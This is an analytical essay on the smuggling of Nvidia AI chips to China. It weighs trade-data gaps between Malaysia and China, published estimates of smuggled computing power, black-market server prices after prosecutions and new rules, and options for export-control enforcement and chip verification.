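When a server is shipped lawfully from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Economists compare the two sets of figures, a method called mirror statistics, to look for hidden or mislabelled goods. On this route the exporter has more to hide than the importer. An unlicensed shipment breaks American rules and, since July 2025, Malaysian ones, but the Chinese buyer usually breaks no Chinese law and may want proper import papers. If smuggling is common, China's figure should therefore be larger than Malaysia's.

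Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reported this pattern for Epoch AI in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China:

3.8 − 0.6 = $3.2 billion

If the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers, it would represent between 77,000 and 102,000 chips, depending on the price. Epoch AI's figures work out to about $31,000 a chip in the Supermicro case and about $42,000 on the Chinese grey market in mid-2025. With the same mix of models as in those two cases, the chips' computing power would be 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, or about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling.

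### Innocent explanations

Differences in valuation explain very little of the gap between China's and Malaysia's figures. Countries usually value exports at the port of departure and imports on arrival, so the import figure includes freight and insurance. Flying a 130-kilogram AI server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen might add $1,000 to a price of $200,000 or more, but China's figure is over six times Malaysia's. A smuggler's markup would matter more. If Chinese buyers paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price and declared what they paid, the $3.8 billion of servers would have cost $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion in Malaysia.

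The rules on origin are a more serious problem. China generally attributes an import to the country where the goods were made, whatever route they took, while Malaysia attributes an export to the destination on the exporter's declaration. For example, a factory in Malaysia might build a server and sell it to a distributor in Hong Kong, who trucks it to Shenzhen. China would record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, even if every declaration was truthful.

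Malaysia has the factories to make this plausible. According to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, the Taiwanese company Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor, in southern Malaysia, in 2023. Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month. If a rack of ordinary servers costs $300,000 (an invented figure), about 11,000 racks would account for the whole gap, or little more than two months of Supermicro's maximum output.

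China's imports of chipmaking tools from Southeast Asia also rose. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* quotes an analyst who attributes this mainly to American toolmakers expanding production in the region. The three largest of these companies reported combined Chinese revenue of nearly $19 billion in their 2025 financial years, far more than customs data on the origin of shipments would suggest, so customs figures can evidently miss billions of dollars of reported sales.

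Malaysian-made servers are an innocent explanation only if they also contained no controlled chips. Customs codes can't show whether they did. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that the relevant codes are too broad to separate AI processors from ordinary chips and PCs. The codes also can't separate a banned H100 from an H20, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until April 2025. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before then, according to Epoch AI. Less than a fifth of them, installed in Malaysian servers and shipped through Hong Kong, would be enough to explain the gap.

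United Nations trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, as AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out. American export law, however, treats them as one destination for advanced chips, so sending a server full of H100s to Hong Kong without a licence would be a violation even if every customs form were accurate.

Misclassification can also produce a gap, and two seizures in Malaysia provide direct evidence of deceit. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The value, S$16.7 million, works out to about S$232,000 a server, roughly the price of one with eight H100s. In October, officers intercepted another $12.2 million of AI servers falsely declared as "electric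 components", as Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia.

If shipments like these reach China and the buyer declares them correctly, the servers appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's. Filling the gap would take about 260 shipments the size of October's, or five every two weeks for two years, which is a lot but not impossible for a trade with dozens of dealers.

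The gap could also understate smuggling. CNAS notes that Chinese sellers told reporters about relabelling shipments as tea or toys. If the importer uses the same false label, the servers appear in neither country's figures. The origin rule hides other smuggled servers, because one assembled in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese if the importer truthfully declares where it was made.

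More detailed customs data could help distinguish between these explanations. If the gap kept growing after April 2025, H20s can't account for much of it. Shipment weights would also help, because an eight-chip H100 server costs about $1,500 a kilogram and an ordinary server perhaps $400. A matching surplus in Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong would suggest that the goods simply took an indirect route. On the two-year totals alone, freight costs are far too small to explain the gap, but Malaysian-made servers with lawful chips could explain a good part of it. Those totals support little more than Juniewicz's claim that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

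### Servers arriving in Malaysia

Several analysts noticed the other end of this trade a year earlier, when shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia rose sharply. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent from a year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. In March 2023 they were $3.4 million. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports, from Taiwanese data, that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI-type processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

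Smuggling could have contributed to the surge, but so could the data centres that companies such as Microsoft were building in Malaysia. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May 2025. The import figures are more useful for judging the size of the gap, since they total $11.3 billion over 16 months and the gap is $3.2 billion over 24 months. Even if the whole gap was smuggling, most of the equipment that entered Malaysia from Taiwan was not smuggled to China in this way.

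### Shipments that name the chip

Some investigators search the records of individual shipments for the names of banned chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

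C4ADS used the government records to identify some of the users. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. They bought the chips under much larger contracts, from companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

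All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates using public records, had used a similar method in *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. C4ADS may have counted some of the same shipments, since both studies cover Vietnam and Malaysia in 2024.

The 50 shipments are worth less than 0.5 per cent of the gap that Juniewicz found. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly, and careful smugglers leave names such as "H100" off customs forms. Its university figure covers just over six months of public purchasing, and private companies such as Alibaba don't have to publish their orders. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, but they are too small and selective to be used to estimate by how much.

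They are better evidence about routes and buyers. Smugglers were already using routes through Vietnam and India before November 2026, and the new licence requirement covers neither country, so those who leave Malaysia would have existing routes to use. The university purchases also matter to the military purpose of the controls, because a weapons laboratory may need only a few dozen chips. Even a policy that kept China from training leading models might not stop a laboratory from getting that many.

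### From allegations to an estimate

Epoch AI separately estimates how many chips left lawful supply chains for China and how many chips dealers sold there, then combines the two estimates. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how widely the totals vary.

The estimate of diversion starts with a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025 and excludes attempts known to have failed. The remaining cases involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100 equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so two unproven cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total.

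Epoch AI then discounts the allegations. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and anything from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 per cent accurate overall. Taking the midpoint of each range and leaving the smaller cases as they are gives:

Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000

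other cases: about 30,000

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The last step is to divide the discounted total of alleged smuggling by the share of smuggling that has come to light. If that share is a quarter, the true total is four times the discounted one.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

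Epoch AI's own simulation of this side has a median of about 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate, with every other input at its midpoint, reproduces almost all of that range. By comparison, dropping Megaspeed would lower the middle estimate from 612,000 to about 435,000.

The report's main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The medians are nearly the same, at 25 and 24.5 per cent, so the central estimate hardly changes. But if the footnote is right, the low end of the calculation above rises from 191,000 to 255,000.

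A detection rate of 25 per cent seems too low. It implies that about 460,000 H100e of smuggled chips remain undetected, the equivalent of three more schemes the size of the one alleged at Supermicro. Large schemes involve more people and paperwork, so investigators probably find a higher share of the chips than of the smugglers. Epoch AI also notes that catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

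Schemes from 2025 may still be emerging, since about 17 months passed between Supermicro's pause in shipments to its suspicious customer and the indictment. The Earthmade Computer case became public six months after Epoch AI's report. The $300 million in that case would buy roughly 10,000 chips at the Supermicro price, a small part of the hidden total implied by the model. If the model's central estimate is right, several much larger cases should appear over the next few years.

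### Counting the dealers

Epoch AI estimates the Chinese end of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, based on what reporters found. Sales per dealer are far less certain, and it assumes between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a nearly 60-fold range.

To allow for companies that arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumes that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and other intermediaries, with a range of 57 to 96 per cent. Using the geometric midpoint of the other two ranges gives a rough figure for 2024:

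75 dealers × 1,560 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

117,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The simulated total is higher than this because a few very large dealers raise average sales well above those of a typical dealer. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20–200 dealers because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for dealers who sold at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year while Washington was restricting the H20. For the two years combined, this side of the model gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

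The 82 per cent figure is hard to check. Epoch AI supports it partly by noting that every known diversion case went through middlemen. But middlemen advertise, talk to reporters and quarrel over payment, so known cases would tend to involve them even if many companies obtained chips without them. If only half of the chips passed through middlemen, the estimate for 2024 would rise from 143,000 to 234,000.

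### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI averages the results from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is proportionally narrower than either side's because averaging usually pairs an extreme result from one side with a more ordinary one from the other.

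That narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two methods have different errors. Their assumptions are mostly different, and it is encouraging that such crude methods give results as close as 530,000 and 700,000. But several smuggling cases appear in both estimates, and some of the Supermicro servers may too. The full span of the two separate intervals, from 180,000 to 2.3 million, better reflects the uncertainty.

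Epoch AI calls it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e were smuggled. That seems slightly too confident, since its combined interval implies about a 5% chance that the total was below 290,000.

Epoch AI puts the chips in known smuggling allegations at about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which would make that lawful supply around 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would then make up 19 per cent of China's total computing power at the bottom of the range of smuggling estimates, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the top. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

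### Why the other estimates agree

CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, have made the other main public estimates. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI presents them.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
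| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

CNAS modelled two kinds of smuggler. One uses shell companies to buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. The other sets up a real cloud company abroad, buys large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and sends some of them to China. CNAS made this estimate before Bloomberg published Megaspeed's import figures, and guessed well what sort of company would later come under suspicion, though the investigation of Megaspeed is not finished.

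CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for individual cards averaged 400. The total came to around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that these data are probably unreliable because, for example, two dealers with access to the same warehouse might each list its contents.

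ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and runs a similar simulation for 2025. Its two-year total is 452,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. It counts each of the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated for 2024 as a full H100, although CNAS assumed that about a third were weaker A100s. Converting all the chips to H100e consistently would reduce the total to about 415,000.

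ChinaTalk acknowledges that its estimate is fragile. Before the Supermicro indictment, its model gave a median of 240,000 H100 equivalents for 2025. That single indictment raised the median by 30 per cent, to 312,000, and another large case could change it as much.

The three estimates are similar, but together they should count for little more than one because they share sources and assumptions. ChinaTalk builds on CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale model borrows CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. Epoch AI also received feedback from people who worked on the other two, which probably improved its report but made it less independent. Where Epoch AI's estimate differs, the main reason is that it assumes more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the powerful Blackwell generation.

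The trade gap comes closer to an independent check, because customs officers collected the data, not reporters or prosecutors, and Juniewicz published the finding after all three estimates. A gap worth 140,000 to 180,000 H100e is consistent with a total of 660,000 spread over many routes, but also with a total of 300,000.

As another check, ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power in two ways. Counting chips from every source gave 2.8 million H100 equivalents: about 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made by Chinese companies and 1,026,000 rented abroad. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated the computing power Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The authors say they compared results only after finishing both estimates.

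This is good evidence that the overall total is roughly right, but weak evidence about the amount of smuggling. If the true smuggled figure were half or double ChinaTalk's estimate, the total would be 2.6 million or 3.3 million, both well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is between ChinaTalk's totals for chips inside China of 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them.

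ChinaTalk's largest category is rented computing power, at more than twice its estimate for smuggling. The article suggests that Chinese companies probably can't use it for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That argument seems weak, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and collect results. If rented chips are as useful as smuggled ones, a policy aimed only at physical diversion would not address the larger source.

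Subtracting every known customer's chips from Nvidia's total sales does not reliably show how many are missing, because the errors are too large. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its data on who owns AI chips, which had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The correction removed about 1 million H100e, which was only 5 per cent of the world total but more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled to China.

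### Estimates that include 2026

There is much less evidence for 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Because this figure measures electricity demand, the number of chips depends on the model. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts with H100s and 14 with B200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the servers, it would power about 1.2 million H100s, or 860,000 B200s with the computing power of nearly 2 million H100s. If it also covers cooling and other overheads, the range might be the equivalent of 0.9 million to 1.5 million H100s.

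All these figures are above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025, and the highest is above the top of its range. The difference could mean that much more smuggling took place in 2026, that Epoch AI's estimate was too low, or that SemiAnalysis counts some chips China bought before Washington restricted them.

Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply 52 per cent. Grunewald also worked on the CNAS estimate, so the 2026 estimate is an update from the same small group of researchers.

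Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, last updated in November 2026, that uses customs and production records to estimate where the world's AI chips are. About 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. A database like this could eventually show shipments shifting from Malaysia to countries that the November 2026 rule doesn't cover. Epoch AI's smuggling model stops at the end of 2025, when it was unclear whether smuggling would keep growing. Investigators had disrupted several large operations, which should reduce smuggling, but demand for Blackwell chips was still strong. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts appears to be a running total, so it can't show whether enforcement or demand had the larger effect in 2026.

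## Enforcement records: what happened after rules were tightened

If tighter rules reduce diversion, fewer American chips should reach China after each tightening, and they should cost more there. There is little sign that either happened between 2023 and 2025. In 2026 the black-market price of Nvidia's best servers in China rose about fivefold. Most of the rise came after American prosecutors charged the Supermicro employees in March and before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for five more countries in November. So far, the evidence that prosecutions reduce diversion looks stronger than the evidence that licence requirements do, but the new requirements are less than three weeks old and Chinese demand also drove prices up.

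### What a black-market price measures

Without export controls, a server would cost about as much in Shenzhen as in California, plus freight. Any further gap between the two prices is therefore a rough measure of how much the controls restrict supply. Comparing the two prices also removes the effect of changes in worldwide demand, which affect both.

Changes in Chinese demand still affect the price of smuggled servers. Suppose Chinese buyers spend a fixed total on them. If the price rises from 4 million to 7 million yuan, the number of servers sold has fallen by 43 per cent. But the price would rise just as much if the number stayed the same and buyers spent 75 per cent more. Demand grew in early 2026. According to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard, three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had risen as much as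 six- or sevenfold between December and February or March. If spending on smuggled servers had also grown sixfold, the price could have risen fivefold even if smugglers delivered 20 per cent more servers.

Quoted prices may also be fictitious. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, follows a broker who spent two months looking for B300 servers in Shenzhen and never completed a deal. Outside a hotel where a seller was supposedly staying, he found forty or fifty people, all brokers like him. One owner who seemed to have a server would sell it only to someone who also ordered eight more for future delivery. Former restaurateurs, gold dealers and beauty-salon owners had joined the trade. When brokers mostly quote prices to one another, rising quotes may reflect speculation more than scarcity.

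### Three tightenings from 2023 to 2025

The effect of the October 2023 rule is the hardest to judge because the main estimates of smuggling begin in 2024 and provide no baseline. An undated Reuters report reposted on TechPowerUp quotes two Shenzhen vendors who wanted $20,000 for an A100, double the usual price. This is evidence of a premium, but a single observation can't show whether the rule changed it.

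In October 2023, BIS extended licensing to more than 40 countries but left out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where many of the later cases took place. This suggests only weakly that the rule pushed smuggling into those countries, because smugglers were allegedly using them already. One alleged scheme through Thailand began in mid-2023. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with sending Nvidia chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025. If the charges are true, that business continued after both the October 2023 rule and the H20 ban.

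Smuggling seems to have increased after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times found that over $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in the next three months, and Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* reports that one large dealer sold racks at 50 per cent above American prices. According to 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in USD1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, demand for smuggled B200s rose sharply after the H20 ban and eased once Nvidia announced that Washington would license the H20 again. This timing makes it more believable that the ban increased smuggling, but the B200 was a new product, and some would probably have been smuggled anyway.

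The ban may still have reduced the total number of American chips reaching China. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) notes that Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban took effect. That is two and a half times the value of the smuggled chips, which cost more for the same computing power than they would have in America.

Malaysia's permit rule took effect on 14 July 2025. Anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips must notify the government at least 30 days in advance and report any reasonable suspicion of misuse, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* adds that the permit also covers chips that only pass through Malaysia.

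The premium in China seems to have fallen, whereas it should have risen if the rule had closed an important route. In late 2025 a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan ($570,000) in China and $500,000 in the United States, a premium of 14 per cent. In the middle of the year, the premium on B200 racks was 50 per cent. These figures are for different products, and the prospect of licensed H20s had reduced demand in the meantime, so the fall is weak evidence that the rule failed and no evidence that it worked.

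The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments covers 2024 and 2025 together, so it can't show whether the trade continued after the permit rule began. Individual cases suggest that it did. In late 2025, months after the rule began, Gigabyte shipped a Malaysian customer the equipment that later turned up in Shanghai. In June and October 2026, Malaysian officers seized cargo from smugglers who had described servers as "components". Such smugglers are unlikely to give the 30 days' notice the rule requires, although the rule presumably gives Malaysian prosecutors another offence to charge them with.

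Annual estimates show the same pattern. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power for 2025 is roughly three times its estimate for 2024, despite the H20 ban and Malaysia's new permit requirement. Nvidia was also selling far more chips, and more powerful ones, so smuggling might have grown even faster without the tighter rules.

### The prosecutions of 2026

Prices changed much more in 2026. The table gives reported prices for a server with eight B300s. The multiples assume an American price of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 after that.

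| Reported | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Recent enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | 1.1 | Malaysian permits since July |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 | Supermicro charges in March |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2 | BIS guidance on 31 May |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4 | Taiwanese charges in August |
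| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 | Earthmade Computer arrest |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5 | None in the previous month |
| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 6 | New rule on 19 November |
| 3 December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | New rule on 19 November |

Four industry sources told Reuters that prices had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply when the grey market came under pressure after the Supermicro charges. The timing suggests that supply fell, since brokers can leave a market quickly while demand usually grows more gradually. However, the sources also cited strong demand and uncertainty about H200 exports as causes.

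The shortage had spread to other hardware by June. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that Taiwan and Malaysia had opened investigations after the March charges and that re-export routes were becoming scarce. Servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) cites Financial Times interviews with traders who said that the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, had risen from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 since January.

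James also reports that renting Nvidia chips had been cheaper in China than in the United States, but by June it cost as much or more. While rents were lower in China, the controls can't have been causing much of a shortage there, at least for customers who were content to rent. The change in 2026 is therefore some of the better evidence that enforcement had begun to have an effect.

The doubling between June and September is harder to explain. The Taiwanese charges came in that period but involved only nine people, and the United States issued no new rule of comparable importance. Newcomers were also arriving in Shenzhen in large numbers, so speculation may account for part of the rise.

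Rents give a reason to doubt the highest prices. According to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, renting a B300 in the United States cost $7.19 an hour in late November. Assuming that this is the price for one chip, an eight-chip server that was never idle would earn about $42,000 a month:

$550,000 ÷ $42,000 ≈ 13 months

$3,000,000 ÷ $42,000 ≈ 71 months

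A buyer who paid the American price would recover it in about a year, leaving aside electricity, while one who paid $3 million would need almost six years, by which time the chips would be badly out of date. Even if Chinese rents were 50 per cent higher, the second buyer would need four years. Either few people pay $3 million, or those who do badly want a machine of their own. 方 reports that Shenzhen resellers have no B300s left and are steering customers to older chips, so very few sales may take place at that price.

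High prices also reward anyone who can still get chips through. At $3 million a server, the premium is about $306,000 a chip. If the detection rate is 25 per cent and smuggling adds $2,500 in costs, as assumed earlier, a smuggler would be deterred only by the prospect of losing about $1.2 million a chip if caught. Prosecution can deter an executive who fears prison, but fines and confiscation probably can't deter a broker in Shenzhen.

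### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

The new rule has so far most clearly affected chip rentals. 方 reports that B300 rental prices in China have risen by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November, while American prices fell by about 7 per cent between October and late November. Higher worldwide demand would have raised both, so the difference suggests a stronger barrier between the two markets, as one would expect if Chinese companies lost access to chips abroad and had to rent at home.

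Other reports support this explanation. CNBC's sources said sellers were offering thousands of B300s intended for data centres with Chinese customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). One seller told GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, that it was selling because of the rule. Stan (2026) also reports, in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, that Asian data centres with spare capacity were looking for American customers. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which goes further than the rule requires.

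But American rents might have fallen anyway. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in recent weeks. Nvidia had begun to restrict renting before BIS did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company had set its overseas cloud partners a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota. Existing data centres have until 17 February to get a licence, so many Chinese customers can still use the chips they were renting in October.

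The rule's effect on smuggling is less clear. A B300 server already cost $2.8 million in China a week before BIS acted. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a top price of $3.4 million ten days after the announcement, but a week after that the price was $3 million. A change of that size could easily be noise in such a thin market.

Some sellers may be looking for buyers outside China. Amir (2026) reports in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* that the reseller was offering the servers to Russians and was rattled by the new rule. A Shenzhen vendor also claimed to have Russian and Iranian customers, according to Stan. These are anecdotes, and analysts will need several months of customs data to find out whether shipments are moving to countries without a licence requirement, such as India. Bureaucracy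 Times points out that the rule does not specify how officials will measure its success.

### What BIS can check

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. That sum covers the whole agency, including the staff who write rules and review licences, so it can't be compared directly with the $55 million enforcement budget mentioned earlier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that even the full amount would not close the gap between the agency's resources and its duties, and describes its technology as outdated.

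Adding inspectors would help less than it should because BIS often doesn't know how many chips they should find at a site. Its licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. Export law generally doesn't require buyers to keep inventory logs, although operators in one trusted data-centre programme must keep them and report twice a year. An inspector who finds 3,000 chips in a building may therefore be unable to tell whether another 2,000 are missing.

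BIS's licensing review has also drawn criticism. In November 2026 The New York Times reported that BIS had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to New Matrix, a Chinese company whose Beijing-area office appeared vacant. According to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), a secondary account of the investigation, Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that the Commerce Department blacklisted in 2024.

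Neither fact proves that New Matrix diverted any chips. It may not have received any, because Beijing has held up large-scale imports of the H200. The company may also have had another office. But a visit and a search of company records are among the simplest checks a reviewer can make. If BIS missed the warning signs in an application for a direct sale to China, where it should be most alert, it could also miss them in an application from a Malaysian company. If it knew about them and approved the sale anyway, more staff would not have changed the result.

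### Why host countries matter

BIS depends on foreign governments for much of its enforcement after a sale. It needs their consent to visit a data centre, and only local officers can search a warehouse or stop cargo at an airport. Malaysian customs made the seizures in Kuala Lumpur, and police in Indonesia searched Megaspeed's office there.

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials could not enforce the American rules without knowing who was importing the chips, and that Washington had not provided this information. He had asked Washington to "give us a list", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With the names, Malaysia could track shipments in a public registry and check whether the chips were still where they should be.

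The complaint is only partly convincing. A data company counted Megaspeed's imports partly from Malaysia's own customs records, so the government could have found at least one very large importer itself. Still, broad customs codes make AI chips hard to separate from other electronics, and an importer may not be the final owner. Washington's list might also have gaps, because its electronic export filings cover shipments from the United States, while many servers reach Malaysia directly from Taiwan. The new licence requirement will give BIS many of the missing names, though it may not be willing to share them.

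Malaysia also told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host or do business with the seven companies that BIS had blacklisted. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the government will check, under Malaysian law, whether chips were re-exported. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has refused American conditions that would stop Chinese companies from investing in the country.

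Singapore has relied on fraud law, which lets it punish someone for lying to a supplier without enforcing American export controls. But fraud law does little against a buyer who told the supplier the truth and changed plans afterwards, or one whose supplier took part in the scheme. It is also slow. The investigation was public by early 2025, and prosecutors were still charging people in November 2026.

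According to Fulcrum, many Southeast Asian governments are willing to enforce the rules but lack the capacity. A regulator checking whether a company has a Chinese parent may have to trace its ownership through the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong, and the structure can change after a merger. Thailand has a further difficulty because the Bangkok company that US authorities linked to diversion in May 2026 was also part of the country's national AI programme.

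### Checking customers, servers and locations

Several kinds of checks could replace or supplement licences for whole countries. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten of them, based on judgement rather than tests. They consider physical inspections and location checks highly effective, customer checks moderately effective, and paperwork checks weak.

Sellers already collect basic information about their customers. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that they also identify the buyer's ultimate owners and check the names against commercial databases of company records. This costs BIS little and doesn't burden every honest buyer in a country. But databases can be out of date, and a seller loses money by finding a problem. Customer checks also matter for sales within the United States, which need no export licence because they are not exports. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying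 Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies have Chinese owners. Chinese ownership does not show that the chips were diverted, but a licence requirement for Malaysia would not cover these purchases.

Customer checks also end with the sale. C4ADS (2026) calls for meaningful verification afterwards, which physical inspections can provide if the inspectors are hard to fool. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The defendants had allegedly used heat guns to move serial-number labels, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check that a server runs and, ideally, authenticate its chips using the secret cryptographic keys built into them.

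Inspectors don't need to check every chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

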